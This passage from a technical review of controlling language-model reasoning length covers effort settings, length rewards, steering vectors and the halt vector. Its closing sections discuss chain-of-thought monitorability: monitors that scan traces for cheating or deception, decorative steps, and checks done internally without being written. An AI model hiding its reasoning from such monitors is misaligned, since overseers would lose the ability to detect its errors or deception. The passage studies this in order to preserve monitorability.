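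The L1 models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to reason with reinforcement learning. It trained for 700 steps with the exact targets, drawn from 100 to 4,000 tokens, and for another 120 steps to become L1-Max. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 points higher than the same starting model under budget forcing, which cuts a trace off at the limit. The exact version scored about one point lower than a model trained under the same 4,000-token limit without targets, and L1-Max matched that model. The content of responses also changed with their length, with words linked to checking about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

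The average response length over a whole test was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and 20% to 40% away on other subjects. Responses that are too long can cancel out others that are too short in these averages, so a user who needs a guarantee for every response still needs a hard limit. But training works much better than just requesting a length in the prompt.

Developers have also used the method in larger systems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with both L1 rewards and five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

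### The effort scale of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Most users don't know how many tokens a problem needs. An effort setting asks for more or less reasoning without naming a number of tokens, and the developers of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explain in unusual detail how they trained one. The model reads an effort value, b, from 1 to 100 in its system prompt. During reinforcement learning, it answers each problem several times at each of a few effort levels, and each response loses:

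penalty = min(C, k(b) × thinking tokens / L)

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀) / τ)

L is a reference length, and C is the largest deduction allowed. The penalty rate for reasoning, k, is k₀ at the lowest effort, b₀, and falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the effort increases by τ. Training compares a response only with others at the same effort. Otherwise, high-effort responses would tend to score better because their tokens are penalized less.

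Why should the price fall exponentially? DeepSeek's argument begins with a single problem. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving it after ℓ thinking tokens. The best length is the one that maximises:

p(ℓ) − k(b) × ℓ / L

At that length, one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs:

p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L

The key assumption is that the benefit of each further token also fades exponentially:

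p′(ℓ) = a × e^(−ℓ / s)

Here a is the benefit of the first token, and s is the number of tokens over which the benefit falls by a factor of e. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and taking logarithms gives:

ℓ = s × ln(a × L / k₀) + (s / τ) × (b − b₀)

The first part of the preferred length doesn't depend on the effort, so the length rises linearly with effort, by s/τ tokens per point. Raising the effort by τ divides the penalty per token by e, so the model should continue until the benefit of another token has also fallen by a factor of e, which takes another s tokens.

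Here is an invented example with a = 0.0002, s = 4,000, L = 10,000, k₀ = 0.4, b₀ = 25 and τ = 25.

| Effort | Price k | Preferred length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 6,440 tokens |
| 50 | 0.147 | 10,440 tokens |
| 75 | 0.054 | 14,440 tokens |
| 100 | 0.020 | 18,440 tokens |

A problem on which reasoning stays useful for longer has a larger s, so the same change in effort adds more tokens to it.

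In DeepSeek's tests, raising the effort from 25 to 100 made responses roughly 2.5 times as long.

| Test | Accuracy at effort 25 | Accuracy at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Measured response length rises much faster near the top of the effort scale than the derivation predicts. The derivation gives a straight line, on which a response at effort 60 would be about 68% as long as one at effort 100, and a response at effort 80 about 84% as long. DeepSeek reports that efforts of 60 to 80 give most of the maximum accuracy with less than half of the tokens. On agent tasks, in which the model works through many rounds of actions, the last step up to 100 makes the work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little gain.

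DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation and lists several reasons for such departures. The instruction can change the model's strategy, agent tasks vary in their number of rounds, and reward rescaling during training changes the penalty's strength. The cap, C, also matters because once a response's penalty reaches it, further tokens don't increase the penalty, so it no longer discourages the longest traces.

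Accuracy also responds less regularly than length to the effort setting. The main text describes a steady rise on software tasks, but the detailed results for three agent programs show plateaus and dips at middle settings. Higher effort made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on every reasoning benchmark, but the gain in accuracy varied. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as responses grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. On GPQA Diamond, it rose by only 1.3 points, so the user still has to judge which tasks deserve the extra effort.

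DeepSeek's public service offers three effort settings: low (50, the middle of the scale), high (75) and max (100).

### Effort settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The large American companies offer similar controls, but their developer documentation mostly explains how to use a setting rather than how the model learned to follow it.

OpenAI's early reasoning models accepted a reasoning effort of low, medium or high. The GPT-5 series, which began in August 2025, added "minimal" and later "none" below low, and "xhigh" above high.

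Anthropic began with a thinking budget in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Developers could turn on extended thinking and set a limit of 1,024 tokens or more, which the model didn't have to reach. Claude Opus 4.5 added an effort setting that affects everything the model writes, including answers and tool calls. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6. The model now decides whether and how much to think, guided by the effort setting.

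Google made a similar change. Gemini 2.5 took a thinking budget in tokens. A special value let the model choose its own budget, and on the smaller Flash models a value of zero turned thinking off. Gemini 3 moved to named thinking levels such as low and high.

All three companies have moved towards named levels, which are easier to choose but harder to compare across models. DeepSeek's comparison from September 2026 lists both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at "Max", but the two models don't necessarily reason for similar lengths at that setting. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting and the number of tokens used.

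### Models that choose whether to think

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained an early model that could choose whether to write out its search before answering. The model was a small transformer that solved mazes, trained on records of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Each record listed the algorithm's search steps and then the best path. During training, the researchers randomly removed parts of the search, and sometimes all of it. The trained model could write out a search before the path or give the path at once. A user could set the mode with the first token or leave the choice to the model.

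On new 30-by-30 mazes, the model found an optimal path 97.6% of the time when it searched, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete records. Without searching, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a model trained only on solutions. Training on both modes therefore improved performance in each, though mazes are a much narrower task than language.

Qwen3 brought the two modes to a general language model. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the model to reason at length, then fine-tuned it on a mix of examples with full thinking blocks and examples with empty ones, each marked by a tag in the prompt. The user chooses the mode. The model could also answer from an unfinished trace when a program closed its thinking block early, although the developers hadn't trained it to do so.

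Joint training can involve compromises. In July 2025, the Qwen team replaced its combined model with separate thinking and non-thinking models to get the best quality from each. By contrast, when the Nanbeige developers trained their model mainly on responses without thinking, its thinking responses also improved. On AA-LCR, a test with long documents, the length of those thinking responses fell from 13,791 tokens to 7,915, while accuracy rose from 53% to 57%.

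For a model to choose the mode itself, the reward has to make skipping the reasoning worthwhile. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, add a small bonus, δ:

score = correctness + δ (if the model skipped thinking) − the original model's accuracy on the problem

Suppose δ = 0.05, the original model solves an easy problem 96% of the time, and answers that skip the thinking are correct 94% of the time. Skipping scores 0.94 + 0.05 − 0.96 = +0.03 on average, while thinking scores 0, so the model learns to skip. On a hard problem where skipping lowers accuracy from 60% to 30%, skipping scores −0.25 and the model learns to think. In effect, δ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept for a direct answer. This method shortened a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on three maths tests by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4 points.

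As a side effect, the bonus leads the model to skip thinking on the hardest problems as well as the easiest. When the model can't solve a problem in either mode, both modes have an accuracy of zero, so δ alone determines which mode earns more reward.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, have the model begin each response with one of two special tokens, one for a short answer and one for long reasoning. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ, and an incorrect answer of either kind earns −1. The short mode therefore has the higher expected reward if its accuracy is more than (1 − γ/2) times that of the long mode, which is 90% of the long mode's accuracy when γ = 0.2. If neither mode can solve a problem, both earn −1, so the reward favours neither.

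This training can leave the model using only one mode. A reasoning model almost never skips its thinking at first, so it may never learn that skipping is worthwhile. *AdaptThink* therefore forces half of the training responses to skip it. *Thinkless* addresses the opposite problem. Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response, so the token that selects the mode gets about 1/500 of the weight in a 500-token response and 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token one. At these lengths, a successful short answer reinforces its mode 20 times as strongly as a long one, and the model can stop using the long mode before learning when long reasoning is needed. *Thinkless* prevented this by giving the mode token a fixed weight of its own. The trained model used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often on several maths tests.

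A simple rule outside the model can make the same choice. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built models that pick among listed options, such as whether to approve a request under a written policy. The model first assigns each option a probability without reasoning. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, the model chooses that option. Otherwise, it reasons, assigns new probabilities and combines them with the first ones. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 39% of 7,800 test questions without reasoning, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94. The rule depends on reliable probabilities and suits tasks with a short list of possible answers.

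A model that chooses a reasoning mode at the start still has to learn when to end a long trace, and a reward for the final answer doesn't identify the step where it should have stopped. Yue and colleagues describe one partial remedy, S-GRPO. During training, it interrupts a single trace at several points and rewards correct answers more the earlier they come.

### What a tight budget costs

A developer can penalise length without meaning to. Reinforcement learning usually limits how long a response may be, because long responses take more compute to generate, and an unfinished response gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) studied how this limit affects a model that is later allowed longer responses. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens and tested it on AIME. The trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the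 original when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000. At the higher limit it barely used the extra room, averaging about 5,000 tokens while the original averaged 27,300.

The same reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, two limits per model and three random seeds. It also appeared after training on a varied set of reasoning puzzles.

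To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time, with a limit of 8,000 tokens for the reinforcement learning runs. The table gives accuracy on AIME.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Ignoring unfinished responses | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty close to the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
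| Forcing an answer at the limit | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Staying closer to the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Each row after the first comes from a single training run, and most of the scores have a margin of error of about nine points, so the smaller differences mean little. Even so, every change that preserved most of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens lost much or all of the gain at 8,000.

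The last two rows are the most informative. The traces in both were correct and had at most about 4,000 tokens, but only those that researchers had cut short did harm. The damage seems to come from teaching the model to answer before its reasoning is complete, not from the shortness of the examples.

To test whether the 4,000-token model had lost the ability to reason for longer or only the habit, the researchers removed its answers and added "Wait" up to four times. Accuracy on AIME with the 64,000-token limit didn't change. But this added only about 2,700 tokens, and "Wait" rarely helps models that have had no such training either, so the result is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

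Training raised the model's AIME score within the 4,000-token limit by 34.8 points. Some of this gain comes from finishing in time, since the original model reached the limit on every problem. But forcing the original model to answer at the limit raised its score by only 8.9 points, so finishing in time explains only part of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, forcing an answer raised the score by 56.2 points, so there the original model had often done enough reasoning but hadn't answered.

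How much the limit lowers scores depends on the task. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only 2.2 points below the original on GPQA, and its average response shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On LiveCodeBench it scored 1.0 point lower, and its average response shrank from 38,320 tokens to 8,310. For those uses, the shorter responses might be worth the lower scores. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that telling the model its budget during training, as an effort setting does, could preserve the benefit of longer reasoning, but they did not test this. They also used only models with four to five billion active parameters.

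A soft budget can do similar damage on a smaller scale. In the final training stage of the StartLux models, a trace earns reward for improving the probabilities of the answer and loses 0.0001 for each token beyond the budget. A trace with 3,500 tokens loses 0.30 with a budget of 512 but only 0.04 with a budget of 3,072. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The hard test in the table consists of pairs of questions that differ in one decisive detail, and the model must get both right.

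| Soft budget in training | Tokens on ordinary questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The tightest budget cut token use by more than half without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions, but it lowered accuracy on the hard pairs by 7.5 points. Even with a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on single questions from the hard test fell by 5.9 points where the model had previously used between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens, though it rose by 2.5 points where the model had used fewer than 512. Zhuang and colleagues chose a budget of 3,072 for the released models, which still lowered accuracy on those long computations by 4.2 points.

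## Writing a steering direction into the model's weights

Steering works only while a program edits the model's activations, and a length penalty requires reinforcement learning, which can easily reward the wrong thing. Another option is to train the model to behave as it would under steering. The trained model then runs on ordinary software without a steering vector. How well this can work depends on what training changes inside the model.

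### What reasoning training adds to a base model

A base model has only learned to predict text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models can already carry out the steps of a reasoning trace and mainly lack the habit of using them at the right time. They took nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model made from it, and built a hybrid from each pair:

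1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their activations.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write.
3. In the test, the base model wrote the response. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activation determined the category, and the program added that category's vector to the base model's activation.

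They then measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid made up:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table shows some of the results on MATH-500. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, the distilled models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and QwQ-32B was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning.

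| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers report an average of 11% for the distilled models, but the figures in their table average about 8%. The successful hybrids steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of them, random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy below the base model's, so the directions of the vectors matter.

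Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new kinds of step. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a direction in the original Llama model causes backtracking only after distillation. But the low figures for distilled models could also mean that Venhoff and colleagues' method of training the vectors works poorly for those models. One baseline is also suspiciously high. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 93.4% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while other groups measured 61% to 84% with higher limits. If its true score were 84%, the hybrid would have recovered 9% of the gap instead of 6%, so the contrast with reinforcement learning would remain.

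### How much a few added vectors can do

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts billions of weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze all of them and trained only one added vector per layer, using a reward for correct answers. A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), used six mathematics tests to compare such vectors with full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 14.3% to 43.8% with full training and to 42.9% with the vectors, which contain about 100,000 numbers in total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 11.7% to 26.4% with full training and to 25.8% with the vectors.

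Better reasoning accounts for only part of these gains. The tests sampled tokens at random, and taking the most likely token each time raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 14.3% to 24.8%. In the earlier study, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full training. But Venhoff and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 51.9%. The earlier study's reward required the answer in a marked box, so most of that gain probably came from learning the format.

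A vector trained for the last layer alone mainly made the Qwen model more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Lin and colleagues found that the same opening word shortened a distilled model's traces and lowered its accuracy, so the word's effect depends on what the model has learned to write after it.

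Trained vectors are easy to store permanently in the model's weights because each is a set of constants added in one layer. However, they apply the same steering to every token of every problem.

Editing the weights themselves makes the effect depend on the input. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, did this to prevent overly short reasoning. They subtracted the average activation in traces under 100 tokens from the average in traces over 1,000 tokens, then found the 2% of attention heads that pushed most strongly towards short reasoning. With v as the direction at length one and W as the matrix through which a head writes to the residual stream, the edit is:

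W ← W − (W v) vᵀ

If v is (1, 0), a row (3, 1) of the matrix becomes (0, 1), so the head can no longer write anything along v. The edit raised a distilled Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 89.0%, and the model used 3.6% more thinking tokens over all the tests. Across three models and five tests, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points, but nearly half of that came from one model on one multiple-choice test, where it had sometimes ignored the answer options before the edit.

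### The halt vector

Neither constant vectors nor this edit can make a model stop when its answer is ready. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, tried to train that behaviour into the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled eight responses to each of 83 problems and kept 457 correct ones. At intervals along each trace, they forced an answer and recorded the probability of the correct answer's first token. They treated the answer as settled once this probability reached 0.9 and stayed there. The halt vector, u, is:

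u = average(after the answer settles) − average(before it settles), rescaled to length one

Comparing positions within a single trace keeps the problem and its difficulty the same. But the positions after settling are always later, so the vector must also encode position. The researchers are not surprised that pushing the model towards late activations makes it conclude, and they use a separate measurement to judge when concluding is safe.

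They first steered with the vector while the model ran. The strength is a percentage of the average activation's size, and positive values shorten the reasoning. Without steering, the median trace had 4,746 tokens and accuracy was 72%.

| Layer | Strength +10 | Strength +25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 981 tokens, 14% correct | 27 tokens, 0% correct |
| 12 | 3,685 tokens, 28% correct | 8,192 tokens, 2% correct |
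| 18 | 3,256 tokens, 56% correct | 18 tokens, 12% correct |
| 24 | 4,619 tokens, 72% correct | 3,180 tokens, 61% correct |

Over strengths from −50 to +50, the correlation between strength and length was −0.82 at layer 18, the strongest of the four layers, and −0.24 at layer 24. The researchers therefore chose layer 18. The loss of accuracy worried them less because they planned to steer the model only after a correct answer was available. However, layer 24 at +25 gave slightly shorter traces and higher accuracy than layer 18 at +10, so the strongest correlation doesn't identify the best layer for saving tokens.

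### The value axis as a control

To check that the effect was specific to this vector, Jayabahu and Adeleke also steered with a direction that earlier work suggested controls confidence. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built this direction in *The Value Axis* from 300 synthetic conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the model had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it. Steering towards high value made Qwen3-8B backtrack less often and explain code more briefly.

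When Jayabahu and Adeleke rebuilt the value axis for their own model, its direction was nearly unrelated to the halt vector's, and it had almost no effect on length, with a correlation of +0.09. They compare this with the halt vector's −0.82, but they measured it at layer 6, where the halt vector's correlation was −0.60. Layer 6 of 28 may also be too early for a fair test. In Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that the value axis changes direction sharply around layer 13 of 36, and they think the representation of value emerges in the middle layers. A later control, in which Jayabahu and Adeleke trained with each direction at layer 18, is more convincing.

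### Why raising the projection made traces longer

The researchers froze all the original weights and added small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the attention parts of layers 0 to 18. They added none to the later layers, so that those layers would respond to the halt vector in the same way as before.

They also needed to know when to apply the push. For each training problem, they found the earliest cut at which a forced answer was correct. This requires the answer key, but only during training. They chose 24 problems on which the model kept reasoning long after that point.

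The initial objective rewarded the model for increasing its projection on the halt vector, which measures how closely the activation points in that direction. This objective failed even on the training problems. In the most extreme run, average thinking grew by 43%, from 6,516 to 9,331 tokens, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 57.3%. The model finished its reasoning in only 61% of responses, compared with 95% before training.

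Suppose, as a made-up example, that the halt vector is (1, 0), the activation is (2, 3), and steering would add two units along the halt vector to give (4, 3). An objective that measures only the component along the halt vector gives (4, 3) and (4, 7) the same score. But the later layers use both numbers, so their output may be quite different for (4, 7).

The successful objective compares the whole activation with the one that steering would have produced:

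target(t) = base(t) + s(t) × m × u

Here base(t) is the original model's activation at token t, and m is the size of the push, set to 25% of the average activation's size. The schedule s(t) reaches 1 at the point where a correct answer first becomes available and stays there. With h(t) as the activation of the model in training, the loss is:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average over thinking tokens of |h(t) − target(t)|² / m²

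The prediction loss is the usual next-token loss on the full trace, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, weights the second term. In the example, m is 2 and the target is (4, 3). The unchanged activation (2, 3) has an error of 2² / 2² = 1, and (3, 3) has an error of 0.25. For (4, 7) the error is 4² / 2² = 4, so moving the second number is now worse than leaving the activation unchanged.

With this loss, the model used 25% fewer thinking tokens on the training problems. Accuracy was 79.2%, and 99% of responses finished their reasoning. A schedule that rose and then fell again shortened traces by only 1%, so the push had to continue after the answer became available.

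The researchers trained again with the same loss and the same size of push, changing only the direction:

| Direction | Change in thinking, training problems | Change in thinking, AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Halt vector | −25% | −24% |
| Value axis | −4% | −2% |
| Random | +10% | +3% |

This is good evidence that the direction matters. It is less certain that movement in other directions explains why the projection objective failed. For each unit of movement along the halt vector, the projection runs moved the activation at least 5.2 units in other directions, compared with at most 3.7 for the runs that matched whole activations. Runs with more of this sideways movement also tended to be less accurate. But the movement stayed within the original model's normal range of variation. When the researchers added a penalty on sideways movement to the projection objective, movement along the halt vector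 almost stopped too, so they could not test whether removing the sideways movement would have made the objective work.

The successful model doesn't closely reproduce the steered activations either. At a typical token, its activations moved only about 8% of the intended distance along the halt vector, and about 30% of that distance in other directions. Training on this loss clearly made the model stop earlier, but perhaps not by the intended mechanism.

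### Results on five unseen tests

The researchers then tested the model on 100 new problems chosen in the same way as the training problems, and on four standard tests.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Thinking tokens before | Thinking tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new problems | 84.5% | 83.5% | 6,617 | 5,014 |
| AMC | 81.3% | 82.2% | 6,280 | 4,760 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% | 49.2% | 10,413 | 7,898 |
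| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 38.5% | 10,808 | 8,376 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 3,101 | 2,495 |

Thinking fell by 24% on three of the tests, 22% on AIME 2025 and 20% on MATH-500. The researchers count accuracy as maintained if it falls by no more than about two points, which is roughly the variation between training runs. They estimate the sampling error at about four points, so a real loss of a point or two could go unnoticed. The reduction in thinking is repeatable, averaging 25.1% on AMC over three training runs, with a standard deviation of one point.

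Some of the saving comes from ending hopeless loops, which is useful but different from trimming needless checks. On AIME 2024, the share of responses that failed to finish within the limit of about 16,000 tokens fell from 31% to 6%. If the additional 25% of responses that finished had each ended 6,000 tokens before the limit, that alone would save an average of 1,500 tokens across all responses, out of the 2,515 actually saved.

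To test whether the model adapts to each problem, the researchers calculated each problem's slack, the share of the original trace that came after a correct answer first became available. On the 100 new problems, the correlation between slack and the size of the cut was 0.70 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). Both quantities are calculated from the length of the original trace, so a trace that happened to be long would raise both. A simulated method that cut every trace by the same share gave a correlation of only 0.11, which suggests that this shared dependence on length has a small effect.

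The adaptation is imperfect, however. The model still used 13% fewer tokens on problems with no early correct answer, though its accuracy didn't fall. A version trained with a push of 10% instead of 25% left traces on these problems almost unchanged and shortened those on the training problems by 11%.

Increasing the training data to 150 problems in a single run cut the saving on the new problems to 0.2%, apparently because the prediction loss kept training the model to reproduce full-length traces. Averaging the adapters from six separate runs of 24 problems each kept the saving at about 25%.

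### Why length rewards trimmed only the longest traces

Jayabahu and Adeleke turned to activations after their length rewards gave disappointing results. On AMC, reinforcement learning with a plain length penalty reduced average thinking by only 5.9%, and a separate budget for each problem did no better. The median response grew from about 4,100 tokens to 4,414. The biggest savings were on the 6.6% of traces that settled on an answer and then kept reasoning until they reached a wrong one. In those traces, the text after settling shrank by 64%. The answer still settled at around 1,650 tokens.

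In their account, the reward is a single number for a trace of about 5,000 tokens, so it doesn't identify where the model should have stopped. Training on shortened examples had a related problem, because the tokens that end the reasoning made up only 0.34% of the loss. Giving those tokens more weight shortened responses, but a 13% reduction in length lowered accuracy by four points, and a 49% reduction lowered it by 24 points.

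This explanation is plausible for these runs but doesn't hold for length rewards in general. Arora and Zanette's penalty also gives one number per response, yet it shortened the same model's responses by up to half with little loss of accuracy. The reward in the halt-vector study may have been less effective. That study also used harder problems, and Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened responses least on hard problems.

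The researchers say their method doesn't beat a well-tuned length penalty or early exit on the trade-off between length and accuracy. On MATH-500, DEER with a strict confidence threshold cut thinking by 45% and raised accuracy by 0.2 points, although its baseline took the most likely token each time and scored only 87.6%. The advantage of the halt vector is that the model needs no extra program at run time and learns from 24 problems without reinforcement learning. A two-person team tested the method on one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on mathematics. That model is distilled, and Venhoff and colleagues found the training of distilled models hardest to reproduce with vectors.

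### Learning from a steered copy

A model can also learn from its own steered output. *S3-CoT* (2026) uses a length direction to make a model produce shorter traces, which then serve as training examples.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a steered copy of the model as a teacher. The steering vector points towards traces that reached a correct answer within a token budget and away from all others, so it favours both correctness and brevity. The unsteered model writes a response, and a frozen copy with the vector added calculates next-token probabilities at each position in that response. Training then moves the unsteered model's probabilities towards the copy's, without having to match activations.

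The method raised average accuracy on four competition tests for all five models tested. The model from the halt-vector study improved from 40.4% to 44.0%, and a newer 8-billion-parameter distilled model improved from 67.6% to 71.9%. With a random, shuffled or reversed vector, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined as training went on. A vector from only 64 traces on 16 problems still raised that model's accuracy to 70.8%. These results suggest that training can build the effect of steering into the weights of more than one model. However, Lu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and in their main comparisons they did not measure whether responses became shorter.

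## Checking that shorter reasoning still shows how the answer was reached

A control can save tokens and keep accuracy while making the trace less useful. Developers read traces to find mistakes and use automatic monitors to search traces for signs of cheating or deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well its actions, outputs and other evidence reveal what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

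Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are worth reading because a long enough chain of reasoning does not fit into one pass through the model's layers, so the model has to use the written text as working memory. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and adding a control on reasoning is one such decision. But their argument covers only reasoning that is too long for one pass, so a short check may not need to appear in the text.

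Suppose a steering vector removes the sentence "Wait, 7 × 12 is 84, so that's right" from a trace. The model may have stopped checking the product, or it may still check it inside its layers without writing it down. The sentence may also never have affected the answer. On an easy benchmark, accuracy could be the same in all three cases.

### Altering one step at a time

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of whether a single written step affects the answer. They change the numbers in one sentence by up to 3, but not the wording. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then make the model answer at that point and measure the probability it gives to its original answer.

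They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Here are invented probabilities for a check in a problem whose answer is 89.

| Earlier steps | Check as written | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

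Altering the check changes the probability by only 0.02 when the earlier steps are intact, because the model can still rely on the original derivation. When those steps are altered, the correct check makes a difference of 0.60. The score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31, so the model uses this check, although testing only with intact steps would barely detect this. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is close to zero, usually with a cutoff of 0.005.

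### How many checks are decorative

On AIME problems, the steps of a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. The project page from Zhao and colleagues also reports that 12% of the Qwen model's "aha moments", the steps in which a model rechecks its work, scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those in a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Most checks therefore had some effect, though often a very small one.

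A 2026 revision of the paper tested larger models on MATH. Nearly 60% of all steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations.

The AI company Thinking Machines repeated the test on 50 MATH-500 problems per model. The table shows its *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* results.

| Model | Steps per problem | Decorative, all steps | Decorative, checks only | Scoring 0.3 or more |
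|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.7 | 59.3% | 56.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.1 | 55.1% | 54.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3 | 35.1% | 36.3% | 19.1% |

Checks were decorative about as often as other steps, so these results give no reason to single them out as fake. The shares are much higher than 12% and 21%, partly because this version cut traces into smaller pieces, so a remark such as "Wait, let me re-check" could count as a step separately from the recalculation that followed it.

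The replication also measured the probability of the correct answer, while Zhao and colleagues used the model's own final answer. The models solved only 58% to 70% of the problems. When a model is going to answer incorrectly, the probability of the correct answer tends to stay near zero however a step is changed, so nearly every step in that trace counts as decorative.

A step with a low score may still be unsafe to suppress, because the test forces the model to answer immediately. Deleting "Let me try another way" may barely change that answer, but in normal use the sentence could begin a long passage that corrects a mistake. The test can also overstate how much a model depends on a step. A model misled by an altered step may recover if it can keep reasoning, as usually happened in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

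Zhao and colleagues also removed steps from finished traces and asked the model to answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. This shows that the higher-scoring steps are enough to reach the answer, but the model might not have written them without the deleted steps.

Training gives a better test of that. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third (the paper reports 66%, which is roughly the share that remained). On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with 20% fewer tokens. These results don't show whether the steps in the new traces had more influence on the answers.

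### A direction that makes a model use or ignore a step

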